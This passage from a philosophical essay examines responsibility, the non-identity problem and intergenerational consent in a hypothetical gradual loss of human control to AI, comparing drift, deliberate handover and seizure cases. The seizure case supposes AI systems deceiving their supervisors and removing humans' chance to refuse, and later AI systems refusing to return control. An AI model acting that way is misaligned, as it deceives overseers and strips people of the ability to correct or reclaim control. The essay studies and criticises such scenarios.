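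Young argues that everyone whose actions help keep such a structure going shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. She thinks blame is the wrong response here. How much a person should do depends on her power, how much she benefits from the structure, her interest in changing it, and whether she belongs to a group that can act. The victims share this responsibility too, because they often understand the problem best. In the drift case, it would fall on the legislature because it has power, the insurer's owners because they profit, and the claims handlers' union because its members have the most to lose and can act together.

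This suits a world in which, as Judith Lichtenberg observes, it has become almost impossible to mind your own business without contributing to harm. But Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objects that responsibility for the future eventually becomes responsibility for the past. If someone should have worked for change but did nothing for 20 years, we can surely blame her for those years. Nussbaum seems right. We can blame a generation for ignoring the drift it inherited, though not for the drift's existence.

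### Firms that can't afford to refuse

Competition strengthens the manager's excuse. Suppose 20 insurers are the same size and 19 of them automate. The twentieth keeps its 200 claims handlers, charges more, and loses its customers over five years, so the handlers lose their jobs anyway.

Kagan's argument gives no grounds for condemning the twentieth insurer for automating if the insurer can be sure of all this. He imagines that the shopper gets a phone call proving that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today, so her purchase can't trigger an order. He accepts that a consequentialist then has no objection to her purchase, leaving aside any influence on other people. Nefsky's account gives the insurer no reason to refuse either, since refusing would be like bailing out a ship whose pumps are certain to start.

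Real firms are seldom sure that refusing would be pointless. A refusal might show customers that they prefer dealing with people, or give a regulator time to act. Even when refusing is pointless, the insurer can support a law requiring a human to review every rejected claim. The insurer would lose nothing to its domestic rivals under such a law. Any firm that would keep its staff if others did therefore has good reason to want one. A firm can't claim that competition leaves it no choice while it lobbies against the law, because it is helping to maintain the competitive pressure.

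Governments face the same temptation. Elson quotes Tony Blair's remark that voters in rich countries resent making sacrifices for the climate "when they know that their impact on global emissions is minimal". A country that restricts automation may likewise see its insurers move abroad. Elson replies that judging each policy in isolation is the self-torturer's mistake. That is true for the world as a whole, but a single country also has the twentieth insurer's problem, which it can't solve by being resolute and needs an agreement with other countries to address.

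### Does going slowly excuse anyone?

A series of steps can be wrong as a whole even if no single step was wrong, as the self-torturer shows. But a terrible end doesn't prove that the first step was wrong. Asgeirsson notes that slippery-slope arguments fail if they rely only on the difficulty of drawing a line, and that the respectable ones depend on evidence about what a first step is likely to lead to. A hospital that lets AI read X-rays hasn't done wrong merely because some series of steps that starts there ends in a world without human doctors.

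Gradualness does give some people an excuse. A manager in the third year, when humans still have 94 per cent of control, has little reason to see her software as part of anything larger. The excuse weakens as the pattern becomes visible, and it is weakest for those whose job is to watch for it, such as a finance ministry that publishes the figures every year and so has seen the trend.

Others think that going slowly makes matters worse, because people never have a clear occasion to refuse. An army at the border makes the need to resist obvious, but few people would think to resist a slightly better accounting system. This is a good reason to fear drift, but it doesn't show that anyone behaves worse in it. People had no chance to refuse in the seizure case either, and there the AI systems deliberately took that chance away, whereas in the drift case it never arose.

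Slowness does make conduct worse when someone chooses it for this effect. A government that knows voters would reject a law handing the courts to AI might divide it into ten small laws and pass one every other year. It would be using the voters' inattention much as a liar uses people's trust.

If the problem is that people never get a clear occasion to refuse, they can create one. A law could require a public count of the decisions that humans still make and a vote every ten years on whether to continue the transition. Voters might well choose to continue, perhaps for good reasons. But they would then have decided to give up more control, so their history would begin to resemble the decision case.

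## Do these distinctions hold for people not yet born?

Regular votes would give each generation some control over its own part of the transition, but they would come too late for anyone born near the end of it. Nina is a hypothetical woman born in 2100 in the drift case. AI systems run most of the world throughout her life, and she did nothing to bring this about, so she seems to have a stronger complaint than anyone. But if earlier generations had stopped the drift, she would never have existed.

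### The depletion case

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a community that must choose whether to conserve or deplete its resources. If it depletes them, people will live slightly better for two centuries. After that, the quality of life may be much lower than under conservation, though life will still be well worth living. Depletion seems wrong, and the obvious explanation is that it makes future people worse off.

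Parfit argues that this explanation is false. If your parents had conceived a child a month later, they would have had somebody else. Large policies change who is born, as Shiller also noted. The British miners' strike of 1974 made television shut down an hour early, which Parfit says changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. After two centuries, probably nobody alive would have been born under both policies. The non-identity problem is that the people who inherit the depleted world can't say conservation would have been better for them, because they would not have existed under it.

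Some harms to future people don't raise the non-identity problem. If a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and it leaks two centuries later, we can assume that the same people would have been born if he had checked it, and that they would have escaped the leak.

The loss of human control is more like depletion than like the leak, because it changes where people work, whom they meet and how many children they want. Nina can't say that continued human control would have been better for her, and neither can the people born in 2100 in the seizure and decision cases, who are different people again. About 7.9 billion fewer humans are alive in 2150 than at the start, but hardly any of the "missing" people were ever conceived, so they are not victims. The people who could most easily say that the transition made them worse off were alive when it began, and by 2150 they are almost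 certainly dead.

However, the problem only concerns choices that affect whether someone exists. Suppose the AI systems of 2130 could return some control to humans but refuse. In the drift case, Nina is already 30 by then, so she can compare her life with the one she would have if they agreed, and complain about their refusal. Her counterparts in the other two cases have the same complaint. It is harder to say whether she has any complaint against the humans who gave the control away.

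### Can a choice be wrong if it is worse for no one?

Parfit thinks these distinctions hold for people not yet born. He imagines two medical programmes, only one of which we can afford. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that handicaps their babies, and treat it. The second would test women planning a pregnancy for a different condition, and advise those who had it to wait two months until it cleared up. Under either programme, 1,000 children a year would be born without the handicap instead of with it. The first would help particular children, while the second would lead to different children being born. Parfit is inclined to judge the programmes equally worthwhile, so he concludes that it doesn't matter whether a bad effect is worse for anyone in particular.

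He suggests an impersonal principle for choices between populations of the same size: an outcome is worse if the people in it have worse lives than other people would have had in their place. The principle explains what is wrong with depletion, at least if depletion doesn't change the size of the population. It is less useful for the matched cases. We can't use it to compare a world of 80 million humans with one in which 8 billion kept control, because the numbers differ. Even if the numbers were the same, Nina may be no worse off than the person who would have been born in her place, because she lives in comfort.

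We need a broader principle to compare populations of different sizes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes the trouble philosophers have had finding one. On the total view, the better future is the one with more well-being altogether. Suppose 8 billion humans would each have a life worth 100 units, and a trillion AI successors a life worth only 1 each. The humans' total is 800 billion and the successors' is a trillion, so the total view favours replacing flourishing people with beings whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this sort of result the *repugnant conclusion*. The average view avoids it, but on that view it can be wrong to add a very happy person to a population that is happier still. It might also lead us to welcome the fall to 80 million humans if the survivors were slightly more contented than a larger population would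 have been.

The philosopher David Boonin accepts that choices like depletion aren't wrong, as long as the resulting lives are worth living. He thinks we find this hard to believe because people who are badly off have usually suffered some loss, and we forget that these cases are exceptions. This may explain a first reaction, but many philosophers have understood the cases well for 40 years and still think depletion is wrong.

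### A complaint without a loss

Contractualists try to explain how Nina could have a complaint even though nobody made her worse off. In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. Kumar (2018) uses this account in *Risking Future Generations* to argue that policies that put later generations at risk can wrong the people who later live. A reckless driver wrongs the pedestrians he narrowly misses, although he leaves them no worse off, because he could not justify his driving to them.

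Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, another contractualist, argues that a person could reasonably reject a principle that left her with a life barely worth living, even if she owed her existence to it. She thinks we must justify our conduct to people who will exist, but not to people who merely might have. On this view, Nina has standing to complain, unlike the billions who were never conceived.

Nina's life is far better than barely worth living, so she needs a different objection. She could say that she had a right to a share in deciding how her society is run, and that earlier generations gave that share away. Gregory Kavka's example of the slave child suggests that rights can support such a complaint. A couple accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over to a rich man as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract the couple would have had a different child or none.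 Yet it seems outrageous to tell the slave that he has nothing to complain about.

Nina's right to a say in how AI systems use the rest of the world is much less obvious than a slave's right to freedom. If she does have such a right, her complaint differs across the three routes. The officials in the decision case knew they were giving away the next century's share of control along with their own, so they owe later people a justification. Most participants in the drift case could say they didn't know they were giving anything away. In the seizure case, humans could say that the AI systems tricked them, although their descendants might still ask why they built systems they couldn't check.

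### What the living lose

Others think that only people who would exist whatever we choose can have a complaint about our choice. David Heyd takes roughly this view, but he points out that choices affecting who is born usually affect other people too. Someone who buries broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child may injure a neighbour's child, who would have existed anyway.

Living people may also have more at stake in the distant future than they realise. In his 2013 book *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine living a normal lifespan, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He also considers a world, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile but nobody dies early. Scheffler thinks many people would then lose interest in projects such as curing cancer, and perhaps in much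 else. Yet most of us live quite happily knowing that everyone now alive will die. He concludes that in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

In the matched cases, a cancer researcher would still have future human patients to cure, but AI systems would do the research. A campaigner who had spent her life improving her country's parliament would leave behind a parliament that decided almost nothing, and her project would have failed even if she died before anyone noticed. People at the start of the transition therefore have a real complaint, which is about equally strong on all three routes.

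The complaint weakens as people's ambitions change. By 2100, few people may have projects that depend on human control, so continuing the drift would disappoint hardly anyone. If only frustrated projects counted, a slow transition would be better than a fast one simply because people had time to stop caring. That seems too convenient, so although Scheffler's argument shows that the living lose something important, it can't fully explain what would be wrong.

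### The paralysis argument

The facts about conception also cause a more general problem for anyone who thinks that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. *The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) opens with the example of a drive to the supermarket. The drive slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so each trip carries a significant risk of changing who is born. The new person then affects other people's journeys, and eventually the whole population is different.

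Some of these new people will kill someone. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every 1,000 accidents are fatal, so 100 additional drivers will be involved in roughly one fatal accident. The trip to the supermarket will also prevent deaths, because some dangerous drivers will never be born. Over many centuries, the deaths caused and the deaths prevented could each reach the thousands or even millions, and we have no reason to expect one number to be larger than the other.

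To show why this matters, MacAskill and Mogensen describe the Dice of Fortuna, a pair of enchanted dice sealed in a box. If you shake the box, you get a dollar. A roll below the average saves somebody's life, and any other roll kills somebody. Most deontologists would say you must not shake the box, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing. But driving to the supermarket for milk looks like shaking the box many times.

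The argument relies on three claims about harms and benefits:

1. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing equal harm.
2. Reasons against doing harm are also stronger than reasons to provide equal benefits. We need this second claim to explain why Foot's rescuers may not drive over a man to save five others, since they would be actively saving the five.
3. Reasons to provide a benefit are no stronger than reasons to allow one. If you could use the last vial of a drug to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five, you should let the other person have it.

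Suppose a harm counts *k* times as much when we do it as when we allow it. If a trip causes *D* deaths and prevents *D* others, and each prevented death counts as 1, the trip scores:

D − kD

With *D* at 100 and *k* at 5 (both invented), the score is −400. Staying at home also leads to some deaths and prevents others, but we merely allow the deaths, so the two cancel out and the score is zero. No ordinary benefit of shopping could make up the difference. The same reasoning applies to nearly everything we do, so a believer in constraints should apparently do as little as possible.

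MacAskill and Mogensen compare this conclusion with the Jain ideal of *sallekhana*, in which a devout person sits motionless until she starves, so that she harms no living thing. They think the conclusion is absurd and that deontologists must give something up to avoid it.

### Ways out that don't quite work

The philosopher James Lenman thinks we should normally ignore consequences that even a conscientious person couldn't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen ask which consequences those are. If we could ignore any outcome below a certain probability, then pressing a button with a chance just below that threshold of killing a million people would be as acceptable as pressing one with the same chance of killing one person. So the size of the harm must matter too, and a drive to the supermarket leads to enormous harms.

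Saying that later drivers are responsible for their own accidents may not excuse the driver, because other people's choices don't always excuse us. It seems wrong to sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even though he will choose how to use them and would otherwise buy them elsewhere. A long and obscure chain of events doesn't always excuse us either. Suppose a magician tells you that pressing a button on a box of millions of unknown mechanisms will kill the person in the middle of the front row. If you press it, you have killed that person, however the box works. In both examples, though, you know what will happen, whereas the driver has no idea.

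In the blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), Richard Chappell reports David O'Brien's suggestion that deontologists could rely on the doctrine of double effect. Drivers don't intend any of these distant deaths, so a constraint against *intended* harm wouldn't stop them going shopping. But it wouldn't stop Foot's rescuers either, since they don't need the man on the path to die. Chappell suspects that our intuitions mainly respond to how vivid a victim is, and he doubts that this is a good reason to give some victims more weight.

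The non-identity problem might help deontologists here. If our acts determine who exists, there may soon be no one left whom those acts could make worse off. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by a trip to the supermarket also owed their existence to it. That is plausible for one car journey, but a policy that changed the whole economy would reach that point much sooner, probably within the two centuries of Parfit's example.

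One might also doubt that sitting still counts as merely allowing what follows. If Bennett's man stays on the patient's chest, he seems to smother her. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't certain about this, but they think smothering is a special case. If staying motionless isn't the safest policy, they say, the safest policy is probably something almost as bad, such as following every impulse and never planning anything.

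MacAskill and Mogensen's own response is to aim at improving the very long-term future. Work that lowers the risk of human extinction has expected long-run benefits to weigh against the harm it causes, while a trip to the supermarket has none. Southan, in *Summary*, a short guide to the argument, explains that this response works only if the expected benefits outweigh the harms by enough to satisfy the second of the three claims. The response also makes morality extraordinarily demanding, because it permits only acts that serve posterity. MacAskill and Mogensen accept this. Deontologists often object that consequentialism asks too much of people, and on this view they would have to give up that objection.

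### Replacing one rock with another

Charlotte Unruh's *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020) offers a less drastic answer. Unruh describes a woman called Ann on a motorway bridge. If Ann balances a rock on the rail, and it is likely to fall on the traffic, she puts drivers in danger. Now suppose a rock is already there and she swaps it for an identical one, which is just as likely to fall but will probably do so at a different moment. If the new rock hits someone, Ann has done harm, perhaps to a person the first rock would have missed, but she hasn't made anyone's death more likely.

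Unruh thinks driving to the supermarket is like swapping the rocks. For any future person, the trip is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one, so it raises nobody's risk. Her paper *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) explores a version of this answer: when an act doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. In the formula, *k* falls to 1 and the trip scores zero, so it is permissible.

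A vaccination example supports her. During an epidemic, an officer can use vaccine from either of two stores. Both contain the same proportion of contaminated vials, which cause the disease. The officer picks the second store because it means less paperwork, so different people fall ill than if she had picked the first. It is hard to see what the officer did wrong, though she almost certainly made someone ill who would otherwise have stayed healthy.

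MacAskill and Mogensen take an opposing example from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to get a larger number of patients to hospital. Everyone in town is more likely to survive with the ambulance than without it, but most people think it would be wrong to buy it. Unruh replies that a constraint against doing harm applies to each kind of harm separately, so a lower risk of dying for lack of treatment can't offset a higher risk of a road accident. This gives the right result, but it depends on how we sort harms into kinds. If we counted both as "dying after an accident", for example, the ambulance would lower the risk.

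The arms dealer is a harder case for Unruh. If a competitor would supply the same weapons anyway, the sale may not increase anyone's risk, yet it still seems wrong. Unruh says of similar cases that we can rarely be sure the harm would have happened without us. That is true, but many people would refuse to sell even if they were sure. Her answer deals well with distant, unpredictable accidents, but less well with known victims whom someone else is about to harm.

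### When the harm is predictable

A driver has no reason to think that her trip will do more harm than good in 2200. Gradual disempowerment is different because Kulveit and colleagues explain how it would happen. Letting AI draft laws without approval from elected ministers makes a loss of human influence more likely, and nobody has described an equally plausible way for the same decision to strengthen human influence. The prediction doesn't have to be certain. Even Davidson, who doubts that every human would lose out, expects most people to lose power to a small group.

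This difference lets the doctrine of doing and allowing avoid paralysis and still apply to AI. We can ignore the unpredictable effects of a trip to the shops because they raise nobody's risk, and still object to a law that foreseeably raises everyone's. An AI company can't excuse itself by saying that all acts have unknown consequences. On Unruh's view, it would have a good defence if a rival would otherwise have released an equally dangerous system the next day. But releasing a powerful system usually pushes rivals to move faster, which increases the risk.

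Smaller contributors have a better defence. Unruh argues that we may impose slight risks on others when a ban would take away too much control over our own lives. People may use gas ovens, despite the danger of explosions, but they may not drop stones from a balcony for fun. An insurance manager who buys claims software adds very little to the risk of disempowerment, and a rule against all such purchases would restrict her greatly. A legislature adds much more to the risk, and it can usually keep a human safeguard without giving up much.

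This defence is less complete for people like Nina. Unruh's own theory of harm avoids the non-identity problem by counting someone as harmed if she is in a bad condition or has lost well-being she once had, even if she would not otherwise exist. Nina lives comfortably and never had any control to lose. A man born in 2040 whose vote matters when he is 20 but not when he is 80 has lost something in his lifetime. The constraint against doing harm therefore protects him but not Nina, unless being powerless is bad for a person however well she lives. To explain what earlier generations owed Nina, we would need to appeal to her claim to a share of control or to an impersonal principle about which futures are better.

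The choice affects what a duty to improve the long run would require. On MacAskill and Mogensen's demanding version, the insurance manager should probably leave her job and work on AI policy, since a permanent loss of control would affect everything that came after it and doing nothing would not stop the drift. But if the best future is the one with the most well-being, and AI successors would live better than humans, the same duty might require her to help the officials in the decision case. Someone who started out worried about harming anyone could then end up working to replace humanity. Doubt about whether the successors would be conscious would at least give her a reason to oppose an irreversible handover.

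Unruh thinks we have only limited duties to the future, which fall mainly on governments and other collective agents. They should take reasonable precautions, such as training ambulance drivers better or setting up a fund for people who get hurt. A shopper can't do this for the distant victims of her journey because she doesn't know who they will be. A government that automates its tax office knows much more. It could keep training some human inspectors, set aside part of the savings for the staff it displaces, and require the next parliament to review the change. If enough governments did this, Nina's generation might still have the skills and the legal power to take some of the work back.

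## Can one generation consent for the next?

Nina's complaint would be much weaker if somebody had validly agreed to the transition on her behalf. Parents agree to vaccinations and moves abroad for their children, and parliaments approve treaties that outlast everyone who voted for them. In the decision case, her elders might have agreed to the handover in a referendum, while in the drift case they agreed to one purchase after another. We need to know whether either kind of agreement was valid for the people who gave it before asking whether it could bind Nina.

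### What makes consent valid

A patient's permission allows a surgeon to perform an operation that would otherwise be an assault. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, permission has this effect only if the person giving it is competent to decide, acts voluntarily and understands what she is authorising. In medical research, the subject must also be able to withdraw. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes. A later clause lets the subject end the experiment if she feels unable to continue.

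Consent can be valid even if it cannot be withdrawn later. A kidney donor, for example, can change her mind only until the operation begins. People may therefore make some irreversible gifts, as long as they know the gift is irreversible and it is theirs to give.

Suppose the officials in the decision case hold a referendum and win it easily. They have been open about their aim, so voters know more than people do in the drift case. But voters also need to know whether the successors are conscious and how they will treat humans in a hundred years. A patient can consent to an anaesthetic without understanding the chemistry because millions of people have woken up from one, but voters have no record of earlier handovers to rely on.

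Voters also might not understand what the successors do later. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies John Rawls's view that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. This view requires rulers to give reasons that citizens can understand. If the successors' reasoning is too complicated for humans, people could approve the arrangement at the start but couldn't judge anything done under it.

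Most of the voters are competent adults, but more than a quarter of the people now alive are too young to vote, and they would live with the result longest. Whether voters are free from pressure depends on what the officials tell them. The officials might warn that a rival country will hand power to worse AI unless their own country goes first, which is useful information if true but manipulation if false. If the transfer is permanent, nobody can withdraw consent later.

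The drift case has almost the opposite strengths. A woman who pays for AI to do her taxes knows the price, is free to refuse and can cancel next month. Her consent is unusually good, but it covers only the tax service. Nobody told her what would happen if a billion people did the same, or asked her about it. Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent* lists comprehension as a separate requirement from disclosure, and cites polls in which most American physicians took informed consent to mean a signed form or a disclosure. Clicking "I agree" on a software contract likewise doesn't show that the user understood it, and even a perfectly clear contract would cover only one company's product.

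Pressure also builds over time. In the early years the woman could do her own taxes, but later an accountant who refuses to work with AI may be unable to find a job. Consent can be valid even when the choice is hard, as when a patient with a burst appendix agrees to surgery. It is invalid when the person asking for it created the danger, as a robber does. The drift case falls somewhere between these two. Each employer who adopts AI makes refusing it a little harder for everyone else, though no single employer made refusal ruinous.

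Late in a gradual transition, a society can't reverse it, even though individuals can still cancel their own AI subscriptions. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic legitimacy depends partly on citizens' ability to revoke consent to something already under way, and recommends that the public be able to raise problems with AI systems collectively after their release. This would help in the early decades if someone receiving the complaints had the power to act on them.

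In the seizure case there was no valid consent, because the supervisors trusted the AI systems only as a result of the systems' lies.

### The man carried aboard asleep

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argues that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. Once people have agreed to form a society, though, the majority may decide for everyone, because the society is a single body and can move only one way at a time. If members could ignore any decision they disliked, their agreement to join would mean nothing.

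This explains why an outvoted minority must normally obey, but it also limits what a majority may do. Locke's citizens give up only the power needed for the purposes that brought them together, chiefly safety and secure property. He argues in a later chapter that a legislature may not transfer its law-making power, because the people appointed it only to make laws, not to choose other lawmakers. The officials in the decision case therefore couldn't rely on an ordinary vote in parliament. A referendum would be better, but dissenters could still say that they never agreed to join a society that might vote to stop governing itself.

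Locke knew that hardly anyone explicitly joins a society, so he appealed to *tacit consent*. He held that anyone who uses a country's territory agrees to obey its laws while he does so, whether he owns an estate there, lodges for a week or merely travels on the highway. On this view, people in the drift case might consent to AI-run institutions by using them.

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), Hume denies that people consent to a government by failing to leave. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages can't really go elsewhere. Hume compares him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would drown if he left, and who doesn't freely accept the captain's authority by staying aboard. Hume thinks we can infer consent only where a person believes the matter depends on his choice. His best example of such consent is a foreigner who settles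 in a country already knowing its laws.

A lawyer in 2026 who could easily work without AI, has read the warnings and uses it anyway is rather like this foreigner, while Nina is like the man on the ship. Even Locke allows a person who has consented only tacitly to give up her property and start a new society on empty land. Nina would have trouble finding such land in 2150, when AI systems hold 99 per cent of everything.

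Hume's argument also creates a difficulty for Nina. He calls consent the best foundation a government can have, but he thinks almost no government has ever had it. Even in the Revolution of 1688, which his contemporaries admired, he says a majority of 700 men decided for nearly 10 million people. If lack of consent doesn't make ordinary governments illegitimate, it is hard to see why it should make an AI-run world illegitimate.

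The best answer is that people can often change a government they never chose. Most of those 10 million could not vote, but their descendants won the right to. So Nina's complaint is more about what she can do about the arrangement now than about how it began.

### The earth belongs to the living

Thomas Jefferson thought laws should expire so that each generation could choose for itself. His letter *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, starts from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they have a right to use it and enjoy what it produces without owning it outright. If a man could charge his debts to his land forever, Jefferson argues, he could spend the income of several future generations, and the land would belong to the dead.

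Jefferson imagines Louis XV's generation borrowing a fortune from the bankers of Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry". The loan carries no interest for 19 years, then 12⅝ per cent a year forever. Jefferson thinks the next generation owes the bankers nothing. The drift case resembles this loan, since people get higher incomes immediately while much of the loss of control falls on those who come later.

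Jefferson chose 19 years because of a calculation from the naturalist Buffon's tables of mortality:

1. In a society with 23,994 births a year, there will be 617,703 people alive at any time.
2. Of these, 348,417 will be over 21.
3. Half of those adults will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, or roughly 19 years.

After 19 years, most of the people who could have agreed to a law are dead. Jefferson concludes that every law and constitution expires at that point, and that anyone who enforces it after that is using force without right.

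People now live longer. If everyone lived to 81 and adults were spread evenly between 21 and 81, half of those adults would be dead after 30 years. A handover that voters approved in 2040 would then need approval again in 2070, 2100 and 2130. Nina would be 30 in 2130 and could vote on it then.

Jefferson says that being able to repeal a law does not leave later generations as free as they would be if it expired, because the people can't easily assemble, their representatives serve them badly, and factions and bribery get in the way. An expiry date shifts the burden of organising from the law's opponents to its supporters. This argument applies well to automation, which continues unless somebody stops it. Under Jefferson's rule, the firms that profit from automation would have to win a vote every 30 years to continue it.

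James Madison admired the idea but doubted that it would work. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, written in February 1790, he points out that the living inherit both the land and what the dead built on it, and can fairly owe something in return. A country may borrow to fight off an invader whose conquest would harm its people for generations. It may even borrow mainly for posterity's benefit, as Madison thought the United States had done in its war of independence. Fairness requires only that later generations don't owe more than they received.

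He also expected chaos whenever the laws expired. People would fight over who owned what, property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and a constitution that changed so often would never earn the respect that comes with age. Similarly, if voters in an automated country refused to renew the law that lets AI run the hospitals, somebody would have to treat the patients the next morning. Madison thought tacit consent was necessary because without it, nobody who came of age would be bound by existing laws until they had expressly agreed to majority rule.

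Supporters of a handover could argue that it meets Madison's standard of fairness, because Nina inherits cures, comfort and leisure that her ancestors never had and so perhaps received more than she lost. But Madison was writing mainly about debts, which later generations can pay off, and Nina can't regain control by paying for it. His standard also gives us no way to weigh cures against a share in governing the world. And the people who made the exchange would not have to live with it for as long as their descendants.

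### Children, falling gold and starships

Jefferson and Madison were thinking about adults who live under their predecessors' laws. Other philosophers have asked what people may do to children who are too young to agree, or to people who don't exist yet.

Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that he thought children have some rights that adults must save for them until they grow up. A baby can't yet use her right to walk where she likes, but cutting off her legs would already violate it. Feinberg discussed the Amish parents whom the US Supreme Court allowed in 1972 to take their children out of school at about 14. He thought an impartial court would try to send children into adult life with as many opportunities as possible.

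The right to vote fits this idea well. A girl of ten can't use it yet, but a government that makes elections meaningless before she turns 18 has taken it from her. The idea is harder to apply to people like Nina, who were conceived after the important choices. *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006) describes a similar dispute about whether cloning or genetic selection could wrong the resulting child, and the non-identity problem is part of the difficulty.

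Claudia Mills objects that no upbringing can keep every option open, since a child who tries everything never gets deeply into anything. In some ways Nina has more options than we do. She needn't earn a living, and she can study whatever she likes for as long as she likes. To explain what she lacks, we have to say that governing together with other people is especially important, which we can't show by counting her options.

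In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in German in 2001, Jürgen Habermas argues that a teenager can quarrel with her upbringing and reject it, but can't do the same with genes her parents chose. She may feel that she isn't the sole author of her own life. Habermas would allow parents to prevent a terrible disease, because they can assume that the child would agree. Critics reply that nobody chooses their own genes, so the designed child has no less control than anyone else. Habermas thinks it matters that another person's intention has replaced chance.

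If he is right, Nina's counterpart in the decision case has a complaint that Nina doesn't have, because officials decided what place humans would have in the world she grew up in. Nina's place resulted from millions of decisions by people who weren't thinking about her. Nina might not find this comforting, since she is just as powerless as her counterpart.

In her 1999 paper on wrongful life, Seana Shiffrin argues that we may harm someone without consent to spare him a greater harm, but not merely to give him a benefit. A rescuer, for example, may break an unconscious man's arm to save his life. Shiffrin contrasts this with a rich man who wants to share his money with the people of a nearby island but can't ask them. He drops gold bars worth $5 million each from an aeroplane, and one breaks a man's arm. The injured man may be better off overall, but he still seems to have a complaint.

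On this view, the purpose of AI matters a great deal. Nina's elders would be like the rescuer if human control had to end to stop a plague that would otherwise kill her generation, but more like the man in the aeroplane if it ended because people wanted to be 19 times richer. Shiffrin's principle is controversial because it also casts doubt on having children, since every life contains some suffering and no child agrees to be born. She accepts that having children is morally more troubling than most people think, but doesn't conclude that it is always wrong.

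A *generation ship*, an idea from science fiction, is a spacecraft so slow that its first crew will die on the way and only their descendants will arrive. By boarding, the first crew deliberately commits those descendants to the voyage. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, the trip to the nearest star would take about 420 years, or 17 generations, and only the first would have volunteered. Writing in *Aeon* in 2016, the philosopher Neil Levy pointed out that the ship would work only if most of the children became crew members, so they would have little choice about what to do with their lives.

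The people who launched the ship could have stayed at home, where their descendants would have had more choice, so their decision is hard to defend by saying that nobody chooses where to be born or that the Earth is also a ship of sorts. The travellers can't choose their careers freely because the ship needs them, but they are luckier than Nina in that whoever is in charge has to listen to them for the same reason. They could replace the captain or perhaps vote to change course. Nina has no say in where the ship is going, though she can do what she likes all day.

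### What can't be undone

Much of what any generation inherits is irreversible, so irreversibility alone does not distinguish a handover to AI from other inheritances. No later generation can bring back the dodo or undo the invention of nuclear weapons. Some permanent commitments are good for the people who inherit them. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy. Most Germans alive today were never asked about this rule, but its purpose is to protect their say in government, so they can hardly object that it deprives them of one.

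A handover is different because it affects what people can do about everything else they inherit. People who inherit a warmer climate can build sea walls and burn less coal, and people who inherit a bad law can campaign against it. A generation that inherits a world under AI control can do these things only if the AI systems let it. *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) similarly argues that after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, people will have civil liberties only if whoever controls it allows them to. The same would be true if the controllers were a few humans, the outcome that Davidson expects.

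John Stuart Mill argued that a person may not sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all future use of it. People who find this too paternalistic, and think adults should be free to sell themselves, can still deny that a woman may sell her granddaughter.

Lending control to AI systems for 30 years at a time would be one way to avoid the objection, since Nina's grandparents would then be giving away control only for their own generation. However, people would have to be able to take control back without the AI systems' agreement. Otherwise the arrangement would in practice be a gift, even if it were legally a loan.

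### Chimps and llamas

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery (not the hypothetical Nina born in 2100) opposes replacing humanity with AI but would accept a very slow transformation of humanity itself. She admits that it would be hard to justify a theory on which only biological humans have value. She objects instead because she prefers her own kind. She wouldn't let anyone kill or sterilise her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she feels the same way about the species.

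She thinks an extremely gradual change would be acceptable if each generation descended from the last and endorsed the next, so that nobody was being replaced at any particular moment. She compares this with humans evolving from chimps (strictly, from an ancestor we share with them). She contrasts it with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. Both stories end with wise and decent creatures in charge, but she would accept only the first.

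AI systems seem more like the llamas, since people build them to be useful, not to be their children. But the sterilisation makes the llama story harder to learn from, because it would be objectionable whoever did it. If the llamas had instead made life so pleasant that the chimps had fewer and fewer young, the story would be close to the drift case. Panickssery would presumably still object, because llamas aren't descended from chimps.

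The evolution example supports the requirement of descent but not of endorsement, since no ape ever endorsed becoming human. Panickssery addresses endorsement with another example, in which she edits her own genes one at a time until she has become her own distant descendant. She is unsure but thinks she might agree to this if she could seriously reflect on each step and endorse it. Her consent would be very good by the standards we started with, because she is a competent adult who is changing only herself and can stop whenever she likes.

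A whole generation can't endorse anything in quite this way. If most people came to favour genetic enhancement and thought it cruel to have an unenhanced child, a couple who disagreed might lose the right to have one. What counts as descent is also less clear than it seems. Families adopt children, and some people call AI systems our children because the systems learned from human writing. If this counted as descent, the decision case might meet both of Panickssery's requirements, though she certainly doesn't intend that.

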